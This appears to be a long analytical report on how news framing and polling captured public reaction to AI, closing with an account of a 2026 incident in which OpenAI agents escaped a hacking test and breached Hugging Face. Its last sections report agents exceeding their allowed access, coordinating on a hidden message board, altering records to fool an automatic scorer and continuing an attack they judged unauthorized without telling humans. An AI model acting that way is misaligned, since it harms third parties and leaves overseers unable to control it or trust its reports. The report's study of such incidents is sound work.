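It is also unclear how common humanlike language is. SciTechDaily's *Does AI Really "Know" Anything?* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Iowa State University and elsewhere, who searched more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries and found that writers seldom pair "AI" or "ChatGPT" with verbs such as "knows". The study counted mental verbs, so it would have missed "went rogue" and "escaped". Newport's examples from July, which include an AP joke that James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, "did warn us", show that dramatic language was used, but he chose them because they were dramatic, so they don't show how common it was. Even a proper count would depend on small decisions, such as which version of a headline to include. Readers who opened Stokel-Walker's article saw a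 headline without "rogue", but the title supplied to social networks is "What OpenAI's rogue agent really did in the Hugging Face hack".

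## Experiments on how AI news is framed

Researchers mostly use survey experiments to test whether a word such as "rogue" makes readers more worried or more supportive of regulation. They recruit people online, often a thousand or more, and randomly assign each person to read one of several texts. A control group reads nothing or something neutral. Everyone then answers the same questions, usually within minutes. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics and earlier opinions about AI. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the texts caused the difference.

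Ordinary surveys cannot establish whether AI news changes people's opinions, because the influence may run the other way. If a poll finds that people who follow AI news are more in favour of regulating AI, the news may have persuaded them, or they may follow it because AI already worried them. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany. The questions included whether people had recently come across AI in the media and whether there should be legal requirements for AI. The researchers used software to work out a network of influences among the answers, but they had set it up so that media exposure could affect opinions and opinions could not affect exposure, so the analysis did not test the direction of influence.

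Surveying the same people more than once helps show whether news changes their opinions, but it doesn't rule out other causes. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed a panel of Americans more than once between March and October 2020 and found that following technology news predicted how a person's support for AI changed. That makes it less likely that the opinion simply came first. But the participants chose whether to follow the news, and a new job at a software company could lead someone both to read about technology and to become more supportive of AI.

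### Fear, support and regulation

Experiments on AI news measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Fear of AI is how likely or how serious people think its harms are. Support for AI is whether they want companies and governments to develop it. Support for regulation is whether they want outside control over it. A nurse may think AI has greatly improved diagnosis and still want inspectors to test it. A man who expects AI to take his job may oppose it and also distrust any agency that offers to regulate it.

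A text can therefore change one of these outcomes without changing the others. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports two rounds of tests by a political messaging consultancy. In the first round, people supported all six proposed policies, whether or not they worried about future AI catastrophes. If people who aren't afraid already favour a rule, frightening them can't add much support for it. So an experiment showing only that a headline raised fear is weak evidence that the headline would help a bill to pass.

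### Hopeful and menacing frames

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, ran an experiment on support for AI in March 2020, well before ChatGPT, as part of a nationally representative online survey of 1,936 American adults. Everyone first read a short definition of AI. Some then read that AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems (a "social progress" frame). Others read that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity (a "Pandora's box" frame). A third group read both messages, and a fourth read neither. Most people also saw pictures of Amazon's and Apple's virtual assistants, friendly-looking robots, or the murderous AIs from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films.

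The researchers combined three questions, about developing AI, funding it publicly and banning it, into a scale of support from 0 to 4. Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the menacing one, 2.50 after neither and 2.55 after both. Only the difference between the hopeful and menacing groups was statistically significant. It was 0.17 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person who read the hopeful sentence would be more supportive than a randomly chosen person who read the menacing one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the sentences had no effect.

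Neither sentence made a statistically significant difference compared with reading no frame. Each shifted the average by 0.09 points in the expected direction, but groups of fewer than 510 people are too small to detect such a shift reliably, so the sentences may still have had an effect.

The pictures had no clear effect by themselves but seemed to matter more in combination with the sentences. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the virtual assistants with the hopeful sentence, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the film villains with the menacing one. An editor makes the same kind of pairing by illustrating a story about runaway software with a still from *The Terminator*. The gap of about half a point probably exaggerates the effect, since it compares the two most extreme of 16 combinations, with only about 120 people in each.

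*Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of whole articles, which might be expected to influence readers more than single sentences. The participants were 1,151 people in Germany, most of them employed. Each read a short mock newspaper article about robots that work alongside people in factories. The article was either favourable or unfavourable and dealt with jobs, workers' autonomy or safety. In one version, for example, robots could reduce severe injuries by 30 percent, and in its counterpart they could increase them by 30 percent.

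Participants rated the unfavourable articles as far more frightening, but their opinions of the robots differed much less. On a scale from 0 to 100, they put the robots' overall value at 60.0 after a favourable article and 56.8 after an unfavourable one. This difference is about 0.16 standard deviations, almost the same as the gap between the two sentences in 2020. Perceived safety differed somewhat more, at 61.4 and 55.8. Everyone read either a favourable or an unfavourable article, so the experiment cannot show whether the good news reassured people or the bad news alarmed them. It also had no question about regulation.

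Brauner and colleagues also conclude that bad news can turn risk into a "dealbreaker" that even large benefits cannot offset, but their own figures suggest almost the reverse. Their "perceived risks" scale gives higher scores to people who feel safer, which is why scores were higher after the favourable articles. Read that way, the analysis suggests that after bad news, benefits counted most among the people who felt least safe.

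### Extinction headlines and nearer harms

Some critics of AI companies argue that talk of human extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim on a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first and third took place in the United States, and the second was split between the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with their opening lines, about existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits, except for a control group that saw no headlines.

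The extinction headlines made people more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was proportionally about half as large and could have been due to chance. The control group had read nothing about AI, so part of any increase might come from thinking about AI at all rather than from the talk of extinction.

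The results for immediate harms were mixed. In the first experiment, extinction headlines slightly increased the belief that AI could cause such harms. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, the only result that fits the critics' argument. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. At the usual threshold of one in twenty, three or four would seem to be confirmed by chance even if all were false. After the researchers adjusted for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment.

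In the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read. This is good evidence that reading about one danger does not make people dismiss the other. It is weaker evidence about the critics' wider worry, which is partly about where money and effort go, because respondents can rate every danger as serious while legislatures and newspapers have room for only a few. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about support for AI policies in their second experiment, but the main text of their article gives no results for it, so the article demonstrates an effect on fear but does not establish one on demand for rules.

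In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public, and that concern rises when messages deal with lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. They support this with a test of messages on 1,063 people. The argument is consistent with the finding that people worry more about immediate harms. However, several of the authors work for advocacy or campaign organisations that want the public to act, and the message that best mobilises people may not be the one that describes the risks most accurately.

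### Nine people in a hundred

In June 2024, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke ran an experiment with 1,985 Americans, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024). One group read about campaigns that used AI to deceive voters, another about campaigns that used it for routine office work, and a third about campaigns that used it to send voters tailored messages. A control group read nothing. The researchers then asked participants, among other questions, whether they wanted an immediate pause in building and using powerful AI.

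In the control group, 29 percent of people wanted a halt, compared with 38 percent of those who had read about deception. With just under 500 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 15 percentage points. The 9-point difference is also a net figure, and because each person answered only once, the results don't show how many people the text moved in each direction. For example, it might have moved 11 in every 100 towards a halt and 2 away from it.

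A rise of nine percentage points in support for a halt is large for one short text, especially since the text was about election tricks and the question was about all powerful AI. Support still fell well short of a majority. The same readers also became more favourable to stricter oversight of AI in elections and to putting safety ahead of innovation.

In a follow-up experiment with 4,451 people, the text named the party whose candidates had used AI deceptively. Support for a halt rose significantly among Democrats, whichever party the text accused. Neither party became less popular, even among its opponents. People disapproved of the deception but seem to have held it against the technology more than against the politicians. This resembles the ripples that Kasperson and colleagues described, in which an event affects people or groups that had nothing to do with it.

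Whether a halt is a form of regulation is debatable. Bingaman and colleagues counted the wish to ban AI as a lack of support for AI, while Jungherr and colleagues treated the wish to halt it as a preference about governance. Both choices are reasonable, but the same answer could count towards a different outcome in each study. Someone who wants licences and safety tests so that AI can develop further would look moderate on one scale, while the other would not capture their view.

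### Few experiments show people an AI accident

In a deceptive campaign, the AI system does what its users want, whereas in AI incidents like those widely reported in 2026, the system does something its operators never intended. Reading about such an incident might well lead people to want different rules, such as tests before release instead of penalties for misuse. Very few published experiments, even from 2025 and 2026, show people an AI accident, a near miss or a laboratory incident and then ask about regulation. None of the four experiments with the most detailed results does so.

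| Experiment | Subject of the texts | Fear of AI | Support for AI | Support for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | AI's promise and dangers in general | No | Yes | Only a ban, counted as opposition to AI |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Extinction, immediate harms, benefits | Yes | Feelings towards AI, in one experiment | Yes, in one experiment |
| Brauner and colleagues | Robots in factories | Yes | Yes | No |
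| Jungherr and colleagues | AI in election campaigns | Yes | No | Yes |

One reason is that most researchers in this field run polls. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60 percent relied on surveys. Only 12.4 percent, or about 31 studies, used survey experiments. The reviewers finished collecting studies in March 2025, more than a year before the Hugging Face break-in.

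Research that sounds relevant often varies something other than coverage of an incident. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) combines a descriptive analysis of American news coverage, which can't establish any effect on readers, with an experiment in a representative American survey. The experiment randomly varies both the message and the person or organisation delivering it, then measures support for regulating AI. That is the right outcome, but the messages deal with racial bias, automation at work and the social effects of language models, none of which is a sudden event.

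*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) varies proposed AI rules rather than news coverage. It uses a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two invented proposals that differ in several features at once. One proposal might aim to protect people from AI harms and come from a government, while the other aims to promote innovation and comes from technology firms. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature affects people's choices. This is useful to someone drafting a bill after an incident, but it can't show whether the incident made people want a bill.

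News of crashes can make self-driving cars seem less safe than their records justify, according to a 2019 work by Wong that Brauner and colleagues cite. But a person who thinks a car is unsafe may decide not to ride in it rather than support more oversight.

The second round of research by the consultancy Engagious comes closest to testing a real laboratory incident. In the first round, Engagious had argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. After the full extent of the Hugging Face break-in became known, Engagious included it in the script for the second round, a dial test in which people register their reactions from moment to moment as they listen. Comparing the two rounds can't isolate the effect of the break-in, because Engagious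 had also rewritten its messages between rounds and the public had heard about the break-in from the news.

A proper experiment would not be difficult. One group could read that an AI agent had escaped from a laboratory and damaged another company's files, a second could read the same report without the damage, and a third could read an equally long story about a new AI product. The third group would help separate the effect of the incident from the effect of reading about AI at all. Everyone would then say how dangerous they think AI is, whether they want companies to develop it and which rules they favour. The main expense would be participants. If the harmless escape raised support for a rule from 29% to 32%, researchers would need about 3,700 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

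### From one reading to real news

Participants in these experiments read one text or a short set of headlines and answer questions immediately. Outside the experiments, a big story appears every day for weeks, with pictures and arguments, and people discuss it at work. Jungherr and colleagues therefore think their short texts may understate the effect of real coverage. The experiments could also overstate it, because participants read what the researchers give them, while ordinary readers skip most stories about AI.

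It is also unclear how long the effects last. Bingaman and colleagues measured only immediate effects and called for research on whether they last, and the later experiments did not follow up with their participants either. If support for a halt rose by 9 percentage points but 7 of those points faded within days, a lawmaker who held a hearing a month later would find little of the increase left.

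Real news also includes disagreement about an incident. A laboratory may dispute the first account, and an expert may call the incident trivial while a senator calls it a catastrophe. Of these experiments, only the one from 2020 gave people opposing messages together. Average support among people who saw both the hopeful and menacing sentences fell between the averages for those who saw only one kind. This is consistent with the two partly cancelling out, but the differences were too small for the researchers to be sure.

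The texts in these experiments are more uniform than real journalism. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite all their real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between groups. This also removed much of what normally affects readers' reactions, such as whether they trust the outlet.

People in a control group also see AI news outside the experiment. By the autumn of 2026, most Americans in such a group would probably have heard that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. An experiment at that point would measure the effect of one more story on people who had already read several, so it could find a small effect even if the earlier stories had a large one.

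These are good reasons not to treat 9 in 100 as a forecast of what a real incident would do. But that figure can't be due to people who already wanted a halt seeking out stories about deception, because a computer assigned the stories. After a real incident, people choose their own news, so a pollster who finds that the best-informed people are the most worried can't tell whether they were worried before they read the news.

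## Surveys of public concern before and after the 2026 incidents

Researchers can learn more about the effect of AI news from panel surveys when they also check what respondents' newspapers printed between interviews. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) did this in the Netherlands in the year after ChatGPT's release, in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic*. They looked for a moral panic, a period of intense and mostly negative public debate in which people come to see a threat as much larger than it is. They found no clear sign of one, and the tone of the news people saw had no detectable effect on how they expected ChatGPT to affect society.

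### The Dutch panel

Dubèl and colleagues recruited people from a Dutch survey panel, balancing them by gender, age, education and region, and asked them about ChatGPT in four rounds between January and October 2023. After removing careless respondents, the researchers had 1,212 people in the first round and 750 in the last. Those who had heard of ChatGPT rated it on two seven-point scales, one from having no effect on society to having a large effect, and the other from making society worse to making it better.

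The researchers also collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from eleven newspapers and news sites. Software labelled each sentence that mentioned ChatGPT as positive, neutral or negative. To estimate what each person had seen, the researchers took each outlet and multiplied the number of days a week the person used it by the number of these articles it had published in the previous four weeks and by their average tone. They then added up the results for all the outlets. For example, if someone read a newspaper five days a week and it had published ten articles with an average tone of −0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1, that newspaper would add 5 × 10 × −0.2 = −10 to the person's score.

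The share of people who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56 percent to 88 percent, and heavier news readers learned of it sooner. The researchers' model predicted that 54 percent of fairly heavy readers would learn of it from one survey round to the next, compared with 45 percent of fairly light readers. So the measure of exposure, though rough, did capture real differences in how much news people read, but it did not predict how they rated ChatGPT's effect on society.

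Ratings on the worse-to-better scale averaged 3.58 in the winter, 3.32 in March and April, 3.54 in the summer and 3.59 in the autumn, always a little below the midpoint of 4. The autumn average was almost the same as the winter one. Dubèl and colleagues report a slight trend towards more favourable views, but their model takes account of each person's previous answer, so the trend starts from the spring low.

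These results rule out a large effect of the news more convincingly than a small one. For each standard deviation of extra exposure to negative news, opinions changed by an estimated −0.01 standard deviations, with a plausible range of about −0.09 to 0.07. The researchers asked about reading habits only once, so they could not know which articles people had read. The tone of the coverage barely changed in those ten months, and nothing like the Hugging Face break-in happened. Dubèl and colleagues acknowledge that they could not properly test whether news causes panic, because no panic occurred in that period.

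### How much the wording matters

American pollsters asked about AI many times in 2026, but they mostly questioned different people each time and often changed the question. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs* points out that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare. Without a repeated question, nobody can tell a change in opinion from the effect of new wording, which can be very large.

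In September, 39 percent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11 percent thought it was positive, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The other half were unsure or did not answer. A month later, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that in another Ipsos poll, 57 percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good. It is very unlikely that AI gained so many critics and supporters in a month. Both shares were higher in October because almost everyone in that poll chose a side.

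Questions about human extinction vary just as much. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters, interviewed between 29 May and 3 June, before the break-in, thought AI was likely to cause extinction. In late September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People can be somewhat concerned about something they consider unlikely, so the difference between these figures does not show that fear nearly tripled over the summer. In October, only 33 percent of respondents to the ABC poll saw a "high risk" of extinction.

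American opinion on the pace of AI probably hardly changed between May and July. In a poll for the *Economist* on 9 to 11 May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace about right and 2 percent thought it too slow. On 25 to 27 July, days after OpenAI had disclosed the break-in, YouGov (2026) put these shares at 63, 24 and 2 percent among 1,559 adult citizens. The eight-point fall in the "too fast" share may reflect a difference in the answers the two polls allowed. The May answers add up to 100 percent, while 11 percent of people in July gave none of the three. If those people are left out, the July figures become 71, 27 and 2 percent, the same as in May.

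### Opinion before the break-in

Many Americans were worried about losing control of AI well before July 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults in August 2025, 67 percent said AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control, and 68 percent wanted the government to regulate it for public safety (Ipsos, *Most Americans support government regulation of AI*, 2025; sample size: The Daily Star, *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*).

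Polls that repeated a question over time differed on whether attitudes toward AI were improving or worsening. In December 2025, 63 percent of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. Both trends could be right if people became more worried about AI and also more aware of its uses. In Gallup's survey with Bentley University, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to nearly 40 percent in 2026, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Semafor published these figures in late July, so most or all of the interviews probably took place before the break-in was reported.

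Worry about jobs may explain part of that cooling. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent in April 2025. That change was much larger than any pollsters measured in attitudes to AI's overall impact during the summer of 2026, and it occurred without an incident involving a runaway agent.

The best baseline is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. It gives results for 1,330 adults interviewed between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 interviewed between 16 June and 19 July, just before OpenAI's disclosure. In the second round, 39 percent expected AI's impact on the country over the next ten years to be negative, and 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate it. Neither figure had changed significantly since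 the spring. The survey was large enough to detect a big change in opinion, since the center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026) reported that opposition to new data centres nearby had risen from 49 to 61 percent.

### The three-point rise

The Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September is the easiest to read as evidence of growing alarm. In that poll, 39 percent of respondents saw a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August and the highest share since Reuters and Ipsos began asking the question in March. The poll surveyed 1,277 adults and had a published margin of error of 3 percentage points.

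That margin applies to one percentage from one poll. A change between two polls contains the sampling error of both, so its margin is wider. For a random sample of *n* people, the standard error of a share *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If both polls had 1,277 respondents, the standard error would be about 1.34 points for the 36 percent and 1.36 for the 39 percent. The standard error of the difference would be √(1.34² + 1.36²), or about 1.9 points. Statisticians usually treat a change as more than chance only if it is at least about twice its standard error, here 3.8 points. If opinion had not changed, two such polls would still differ by 3 points or more about 12 times in 100.

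The August sample may have been larger, because Reuters/Ipsos polls vary in size. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports 4,531 respondents for the June poll. With about 4,500 people in August and 1,277 in September, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 points, putting a 3-point rise almost exactly at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Rounding alone could determine whether the rise passes that threshold, since the unrounded gap between "36" and "39" could be anything from 2 to 4 points. The formula also assumes a simple random sample, and weighting an online panel to match the population usually adds some error.

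The fact that September's figure was the highest since March is weak evidence that concern rose. If opinion stayed the same across seven monthly polls, the last would still show the highest figure about one time in seven. Pollsters would need around 4,100 people in each poll to have a good chance of detecting a real rise from 36 to 39 percent. If an investigator cleared an AI system and the next poll was 3 points lower, that would be equally weak evidence that the finding had calmed anyone.

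### Attitudes, priorities and rules

Other repeated questions gave mixed results. Quinnipiac found in late September that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its March poll. In October, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reported that 66 percent wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025. If each Navigator poll had about 1,000 respondents, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But it could have happened at any time in those ten months. The stable Annenberg figures suggest it came after mid-July, though the two organisations asked different questions.

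The clearest change was in how important people considered AI. Navigator asks people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. Agenda-setting theory predicts that priorities will change more than opinions. Many people also already held worrying beliefs about AI. In Jain's June poll, 25 percent of voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not put AI among their top two issues. Even in October, far fewer people in Navigator's poll chose AI than inflation and the cost of living, which 61 percent chose.

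Changes in the national figures can also hide differences between groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and September 2026. Concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 percent. Three years is too long to connect the increase with any one incident. But the difference between the groups suggests that politics or choice of news source matters, since liberals and conservatives could read about the same break-in.

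| Repeated question | Earlier result | Later result | Timing of the later interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semafor, on Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | Nearly 40% (2026) | Probably before the break-in was news |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) | Before |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) | Just before |
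| The Straits Times, on Reuters/Ipsos: AI has a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | After, as in August |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | About the same (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | After |
| Navigator Research: wants more regulation of AI | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) | After |
| Navigator Research: AI is a top-five issue | 7% (December 2025) | 21% (October 2026) | After |

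Pollsters asked some questions only once, but the answers still describe public opinion at the time. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults conducted from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose between the two, 52 percent were more concerned about human misuse and 33 percent about autonomous agents. So the older fear of human misuse was still more common after two months of news about agents that had acted without permission.

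Most people in the CBS poll wanted to slow AI development, and very few wanted to stop it. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Ipsos had already found a large majority for outside control in August 2025.

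Two YouGov polls from the same week in September seem to conflict on whether concern was partisan. CBS News says that views in its poll did not closely follow party or age. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in the poll for the *Economist* on 18 to 21 September. The parties may well agree that AI is risky but differ on how serious the danger is, which only a question about degree would reveal.

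### Other news in the same months

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in late July, so the rise in concern between the August and September Reuters/Ipsos polls isn't a before-and-after comparison for that incident. Between the two polls, an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned publicly that AI could wipe out humanity, and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, put the chance of this within ten years at more than 10 percent. Leaders of major AI companies were also calling for a slowdown, and 69 percent of people in the September poll said they had followed that news. Many of them could have found such a warning from the people who build AI more alarming than a break-in at a company they had never heard of.

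AI was also becoming an election issue before the midterms of 3 November. Protesters opposed data centres in dozens of states, and New York and Texas paused permits for large ones. President Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and met technology leaders at the White House. People who told Navigator in October that Congress should make AI a priority might have been thinking about runaway agents, a noisy data centre nearby, a lost job or a candidate's advertisement, and Navigator's question does not separate these reasons.

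Researchers could better isolate the effect of one incident by comparing people who happen to answer a survey before the story breaks with people who answer after it. They could have done this for OpenAI's disclosure if the Annenberg interviews had continued for two weeks after 19 July. They would have had to adjust for differences between the groups, since people who answer late may be busier or harder to reach. But the Anthropic resignation could not have affected the comparison, because it came more than a month later.

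## The Hugging Face incident of 2026 and the official response

Polls could not isolate the effect of the Hugging Face break-in on public opinion because too much else happened in the same months. Official decisions are easier to trace because letters, bills and lawsuits are dated and usually include reasons. Process tracing uses these records to reconstruct a single case step by step and test whether one event caused a later one.

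### How process tracing works

An investigator starts with rival explanations and works out what evidence to expect if each were true. Suppose a senator introduces an AI bill in September, and someone argues that an incident in July led her to write it. If her staff have a draft from May, the incident cannot be the origin of the bill, though it may explain why she introduced it when she did. Political scientists call this a hoop test, and failing it rules an explanation out. A first draft from August would pass the test, but the senator could have started the bill for another reason. A memo in which she tells her staff to draft a bill because of the incident would be a "smoking gun". It would come close to proving the explanation, but its absence would prove little, since few senators publish their memos.

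Most evidence is weaker than a memo. The sponsor may mention the incident in a speech, for example, but sponsors also mention recent incidents when they present bills they had already planned. Suppose an investigator thinks at first that there is a 50 percent chance the incident prompted the bill. She expects a sponsor to mention the incident 90 percent of the time if it prompted the bill, and 30 percent of the time if it did not. If the sponsor mentions it, the probability that it prompted the bill rises to (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75. If the incident is so famous that sponsors mention it 60 percent of the time even for bills they had already planned, the probability rises only to 0.6.

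### The account from July to September

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability, entered parts of Hugging Face's systems, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. The public learned the details in stages over about two months.

When Hugging Face published its first notice on 16 July, it did not know whose agents had broken in. The notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system had conducted from start to finish. The company had found no tampering with public models, was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data, and had informed law enforcement. The notice got some coverage, including Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) on 20 July, but according to Hindustan Times' *'Primarily a PR story'*, "no one really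 cared" then.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. They had been trying to solve a test, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards to measure what they could do. The incident was less alarming in that no criminal gang or foreign government was behind it, but more alarming in that nobody had sent the agents and one of the world's leading laboratories had lost control of its own software. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Newport, called it "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares". Deutsche Welle's report, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), attributed the word "rogue" to OpenAI, though the company's post had not used it. Within a day Fortune (2026) asked whether the incident would finally lead to regulation.

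The known damage hardly changed between 16 and 21 July, so it cannot explain the jump in attention. Kasperson and colleagues' idea of signal value fits well, since the second announcement suggested that the people in charge did not control what they were running. But OpenAI is also far more famous than Hugging Face, and its admission would have made news anyway.

Later in July Hugging Face published a 23-page timeline, and OpenAI added to its post. Some of the new information was reassuring. The more capable of the two models was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release and had now shut down. OpenAI had found nothing else as severe, but it had found that the agents also used four accounts on other companies' services, and a few more during other tests.

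On 29 July, Fortune (2026) took the timeline as further reassurance, reporting that the AI had not known it was hacking and might not even have considered its work cheating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) contradicted that interpretation on 26 August, reporting that agents had joined the attack although their own reasoning described it as outside their task. One agent, quoted in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but continued with it.

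The August reports also revealed a much larger event. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 had taken part in the attack. These agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. At least a fifth of the agents whose records METR examined showed clear interest in altering those records, and about 7 percent did so, on a small scale. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) highlighted that agents considered telling a human in only six of about 1,300 transcripts, and none did.

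OpenAI had also missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it, according to the technical report OpenAI published with its August post. The agents' activity then caused an outage. OpenAI took the affected system offline on 5 July, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began within days. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but other agents then gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, which OpenAI did not notice until 19 July.

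These reports also contained some good news. OpenAI's customers were unaffected. Some agents refused to take part, and METR found that those that altered their records were trying to deceive the scorer, not human investigators. WeLiveSecurity, a security company's news site, reported from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat conference in early August that the attack had been much slower than people assumed, so defenders had had time to stop it. OpenAI calculated that its late-August monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring techniques with the benefit of hindsight, so the calculation may overstate how well the monitoring it could have used in July would have worked.

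METR's account is the only independent one, and METR is open about its limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, which excluded the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and could remove non-public information from their report. They had so much text to read that they relied heavily on AI tools, which they say are often unreliable. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They also write that they were aware, when making judgement calls about wording, that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. These conditions would tend to make the report milder, so they give little reason to think that METR exaggerated.

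80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists two September disclosures about events before July. On 4 September, independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June. A week later, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had attacked the software service RubyGems and said they had carried out only "benign tasks" there. In this case, the inquiries corrected the first reports mainly by showing that those reports had understated what happened. The reassuring details were mostly about motive and damage, and the best known, that the agents did not know what they were doing, was wrong.

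### Human failure or unintended ends

Many security experts thought the headlines about rogue machines missed the point. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made this argument most strongly in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026). She said OpenAI had neglected basic engineering practices that would have prevented the incident, and that talk of autonomy suited the company because it excused the staff and made the product look powerful. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reached a similar conclusion.

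OpenAI's reports support much of this. OpenAI was not running its monitors on the test, and staff who saw warnings did not pass them to the right people. The test was also partly broken. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI later reran the test with the instructions and controls it uses for ChatGPT and found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

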